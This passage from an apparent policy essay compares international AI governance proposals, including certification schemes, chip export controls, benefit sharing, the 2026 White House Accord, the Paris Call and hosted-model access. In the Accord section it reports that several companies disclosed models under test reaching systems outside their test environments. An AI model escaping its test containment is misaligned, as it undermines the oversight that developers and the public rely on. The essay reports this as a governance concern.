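Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, had earlier proposed a plan that relies more on trade than on aid. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, much as international bodies check national regulators in aviation and shipping. Each country's regulator would apply agreed minimum standards to its AI companies, and the organisation would judge whether the regulator was doing its job. According to GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail because its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them.

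Certified countries could then refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country or to import goods from it that were made using AI at any stage. Governments often avoid imposing such penalties because they lose trade and would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

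The plan is much clearer about the penalty than about the reward. A developing country that qualified would mainly keep the trade it already had. The organisation might also monitor AI companies for countries without inspectors, and it or another body would share safe AI technology. The import ban could be very harsh. So many firms now use AI that a strict ban would cover most manufactured exports, and a clothing factory could lose its foreign customers because its government had failed to supervise an AI laboratory.

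The table sets both plans beside the Helsinki draft of the Hague Code.

| | Draft Hague Code, 2000 | O'Keefe | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | Any subscribing state that chooses to | Members that gain most from AI, as a duty | Certified states, by trading freely with one another |
| What the recipient must do | Give up missile "and/or" launcher programmes | Regulate advanced AI and help keep chips from outsiders | Regulate civilian AI to the agreed standard |
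| Who judges | Each donor | Inspectors, other members and, informally, the most powerful states | The new organisation |
| What happens on breach | Not specified | Expulsion and loss of advanced chips and models | Loss of certification, and with it trade in AI goods and chips |

### Sharing with and without conditions

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares many possible arrangements instead of proposing one. Leading countries could share access to finished systems, the money that AI earns, or the means of developing AI, such as chips and data. A government might do any of these without a safety agreement, to reduce poverty or to help poorer countries depend less on foreign technology.

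Leading countries could also make the benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. Dennis and colleagues see this as a way to win over states that would otherwise stay out for fear of holding back their own AI industries. They think such deals may need monitoring but do not settle who would judge compliance.

The donor could break the deal, and a country that has built its plans around foreign AI could be worse off after losing it than if it had never received it. A donor might also attach conditions that have little to do with safety, such as requiring the recipient to use only cloud services from the donor's own companies or not to develop a competing model. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, many projects for sharing green technology came with patent and licensing terms that made it hard for the receiving countries to adapt the technology.

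Sharing AI technology might make AI development more dangerous. If a country that was far behind received enough technology to narrow the gap, it might join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Cash or access to a finished model would probably carry less of this risk than chips or training methods.

The sums on offer have been small. In 2024 the United States launched a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. That would buy about 2,700 H200 chips, less than a tenth of the number of AI chips India has arranged for its own companies and researchers.

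Other work from 2025 gives more weight to the donor's interests. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the US government to help other countries use AI applications, which it said would "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" (CNAS, 2025), meaning large computing centres under a country's own control. It also recommended working with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in compute. In such a deal, the recipient's restraint would partly mean staying behind the United States in compute, however safe its AI was.

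Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to the nuclear model. It examines how control over compute could support AI versions of the NPT and of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections. It also considers how to give states a reason to take part.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. It distinguishes benefits that spread through the market from those shared deliberately, for example under a "windfall clause", an AI company's advance promise to give away part of any enormous profits. A windfall clause would not require restraint from the countries that received the money.

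### What governments offered in the autumn of 2026

President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the two-page text calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the commitments voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves".

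None of these measures concerns other countries' access to AI. Nvidia was among the signatories, but its commitments were also about safety. The Accord responded to a real problem. According to Mascellino, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

The Paris Call of 9 November comes a little closer to addressing access, because Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to common methods for evaluating models, to outside evaluation and to sharing information about serious incidents. The text offers no models, chips or money to states that meet these commitments.

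The signatories of the Paris Call promised to publish their safety test results, except sensitive findings, in a collection anyone can use. That would help a small country decide whether to trust a foreign model, but it would not help the country obtain one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained the Call was too weak.

Lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's page lists nine states, including Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian government, lists six states, not including Sierra Leone, and ten companies. It adds that others can still sign.

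Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He is not reported to have proposed any reward for states that accept the framework.

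The most concrete idea about access came from the Bridgetown summit, where participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". As Xinhua describes them, the pools would be aid with no safety conditions. They would still need a donor and, in countries such as Pakistan or Brazil, possibly an American licence for the chips.

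### Hosted models and satellite launches

O'Keefe uses the NPT and the IAEA as loose models, while Trager and colleagues look to aviation, shipping and banking. Rockets are also a useful comparison because a supplier can sell a satellite launch without handing over the rocket. Similarly, a company can host an AI model on its own computers and answer customers' requests over the internet without giving them the chips or the model's parameters.

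Several countries can already use hosted AI models but cannot freely import advanced chips. According to Dennis and colleagues, only six UN members were shut out of all three of the best-known American services, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in January 2025: Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. None of the three services excluded Egypt, Pakistan or Saudi Arabia, although exports of advanced chips to these countries need an American licence.

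Hosting an AI model separates the benefit from the danger less well than a launch service does. A satellite may carry a military camera, but its owner cannot turn it into a missile, and the launch company can inspect it before the flight. A hosted model that helps a hospital write software could also help a criminal attack a hospital. The AI company can refuse requests and close accounts, but it has to judge millions of requests, often without knowing who is asking or why. A customer can also use the model's answers to train a smaller model and keep it permanently.

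Hosting gives more control over who can build the next generation of models. A country that only rents access to a model does not gain the chips or experience needed to train a leading one, which is presumably why CNAS likes the idea. For the same reason, hosting would not satisfy a government that wants its own AI industry, just as buying launches abroad did not satisfy India.

Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for uses that also protect the donors, such as detecting dangerous diseases or defending computer networks. As a precedent, they cite the United States' practice of giving other governments, including China, data on orbiting objects to prevent collisions. Disease detection fits that precedent fairly well, but network defence fits it less well because a tool that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

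### When the supplier withdraws

Once a satellite is in orbit, its owner can usually go on using it after a quarrel with the country that launched it, but a donor can cut off access to a hosted AI model the same day. O'Keefe worries that a state might take chips or model parameters, leave the agreement and keep them. Hosted access removes that risk almost entirely, which makes it attractive to donors. But it worsens the problem Dennis and colleagues describe, since the recipient is left with nothing if the donor changes its mind. Installing chips in the recipient's own data centre protects the recipient better, but gives the donor less protection.

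An agreement could reduce the recipient's risk by, for example, requiring several months' notice before a cut-off or promising access to more than one company's models. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons beyond their control. The regional chip pools proposed in Bridgetown could provide a similar reserve if they were large enough and ran models that no foreign company could switch off.

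A country could also lose access without doing anything wrong. Under the Paris Call, companies promise to be able to shut down models under their control. This is a sensible precaution, but if a company shut down a model after an accident in California, a ministry in Sierra Leone that relied on the model would lose access too.

Losing AI could hurt a country far more than losing satellite launches. Most states need a launch only every few years, if at all, while schools, clinics, banks and tax offices may come to depend on AI. O'Keefe compares AI chips to highly enriched uranium but acknowledges that AI has many more harmless uses. Because a cut-off would disrupt so many of these uses, it is a strong threat, but a disproportionate one if the offence is poor supervision of a single laboratory. A fairer system would begin by refusing chips for large training clusters and keep ordinary hosted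 services available for as long as possible.

### Who writes the rules

A group of rocket exporters wrote the first draft of the Hague Code, and many other states never felt that it was theirs. Chips for Peace could begin similarly. O'Keefe says it might at first look like a new version of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. But he also wants the countries receiving benefits to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning, and to lead in describing the benefits they want. The MTCR's members offered outsiders much less than that. Even so, the countries that control the chips, unlike the others, would lose little by leaving such talks.

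Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI companies seats on the board of the organisation they propose. They also think a small group of states may have to start, and its readiness to go ahead alone could push a larger group towards agreement. The Code's sponsors used similar pressure when they fixed an opening date. The plan allows six months after a summit to agree on the organisation's structure, which would leave a small foreign ministry little time to do more than react.

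Guterres would prefer to include every country from the start. In Shanghai in July he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to UN News (2026). The UN has so far been slow on missiles, and one year is little time for nearly 200 governments to agree on anything binding about AI.

Military AI would also come up in a wider negotiation. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect agreement on those to take longer. They are probably right, and the exclusion makes their plan easier to negotiate. But if the rules bound a civilian laboratory in Lahore and not the Pentagon's systems, Pakistan could object, as it did to the Code, that the rules ignored the strongest powers' arsenals.

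### Whether anyone would owe the help

O'Keefe's proposal goes well beyond the incentive clause dropped from the Code, because it would oblige the countries that gain most from AI to share those gains. But if the obligation sets no amount, a rich country could run one training course and say that it had contributed. O'Keefe notes that some people in developing countries feel the IAEA's programmes for sharing benefits have fallen short, and he expects funding to be a problem for AI as well.

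Hosted access belongs to private companies, so a government that promised it would have to pay the companies or compel them to provide it. The Accord created no new legal requirements, even for safety, which suggests that the current US administration would be reluctant to compel them.

Basic AI services might be affordable to provide. In 2024, a model as good as the first ChatGPT cost about seven cents per million tokens. At that price, a million tokens for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people would cost around $105 million, close to what the American partnership pledged in total. But the best models are now far better than that and cost much more to use.

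It would be cheaper to promise to sell hosted access at the normal price to any state that kept the rules, much as Chow wanted the main space powers to sell launches to everyone. This promise would be easy to check, because a customer knows at once if a company has turned it away. Most countries can already buy these services, so the promise would be valuable mainly as a guarantee. Dennis and colleagues accept that sharing schemes may be unnecessary if the market spreads AI's benefits by itself.

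It is also unclear what most states would give in return. Kenya has no leading AI laboratory to restrain, just as San Marino had no missiles when it subscribed to the Hague Code. Kenya could still promise not to pass chips on to countries under restrictions, and not to use lax safety laws to attract companies. Those promises would be useful, since a developer could otherwise move a dangerous project to wherever the rules were weakest. But the companies with the most advanced models are mainly in the United States and China, the countries that least need access to anyone else's AI.

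### What a state could get without joining

The Hague Code denied nothing to states that stayed out, as India's years outside it showed. A state that rejected Chips for Peace could lose its supply of advanced chips, and a state without a certificate under the plan by Trager and colleagues could lose export markets as well. Both plans combine rules like the Code's with export controls like the MTCR's, so developing countries would have more reason to object to them than India and Brazil had to object to the Code.

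They would also have more to gain. When Argentina gave up its missile, no agreement specified what a state should receive for its restraint. With certification, a government would at least know what it had to do, and a country that met the standard could demand an explanation if suppliers still refused to sell it chips.

Few excluded states could make advanced chips themselves. India, Iran and North Korea all built launchers despite sanctions, and their engineers kept what they learned. Advanced chips depend on far fewer suppliers. In 2024, according to O'Keefe, one Taiwanese company made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company made the machines needed to print them. China might be able to replace these suppliers, but Egypt could not.

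AI models are much easier to obtain than rockets. A rocket stage is large, and its buyer has to learn how to fly it, whereas anyone with a good connection can download an open-weight model in a few hours. States can also get around an export ban by using smuggled chips or foreign cloud services, and O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions. A ban could therefore keep most excluded states from training the most advanced models, but not from using somewhat less capable ones.

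The signatories of the Paris Call have not tried to close off open models. They acknowledge that people can remove the models' safeguards, but they want to preserve the benefits for research, innovation and safety. As long as good open models are free, a state has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for slightly better hosted ones. Donors might then have to offer chips, which they could not take back if the state left the agreement.
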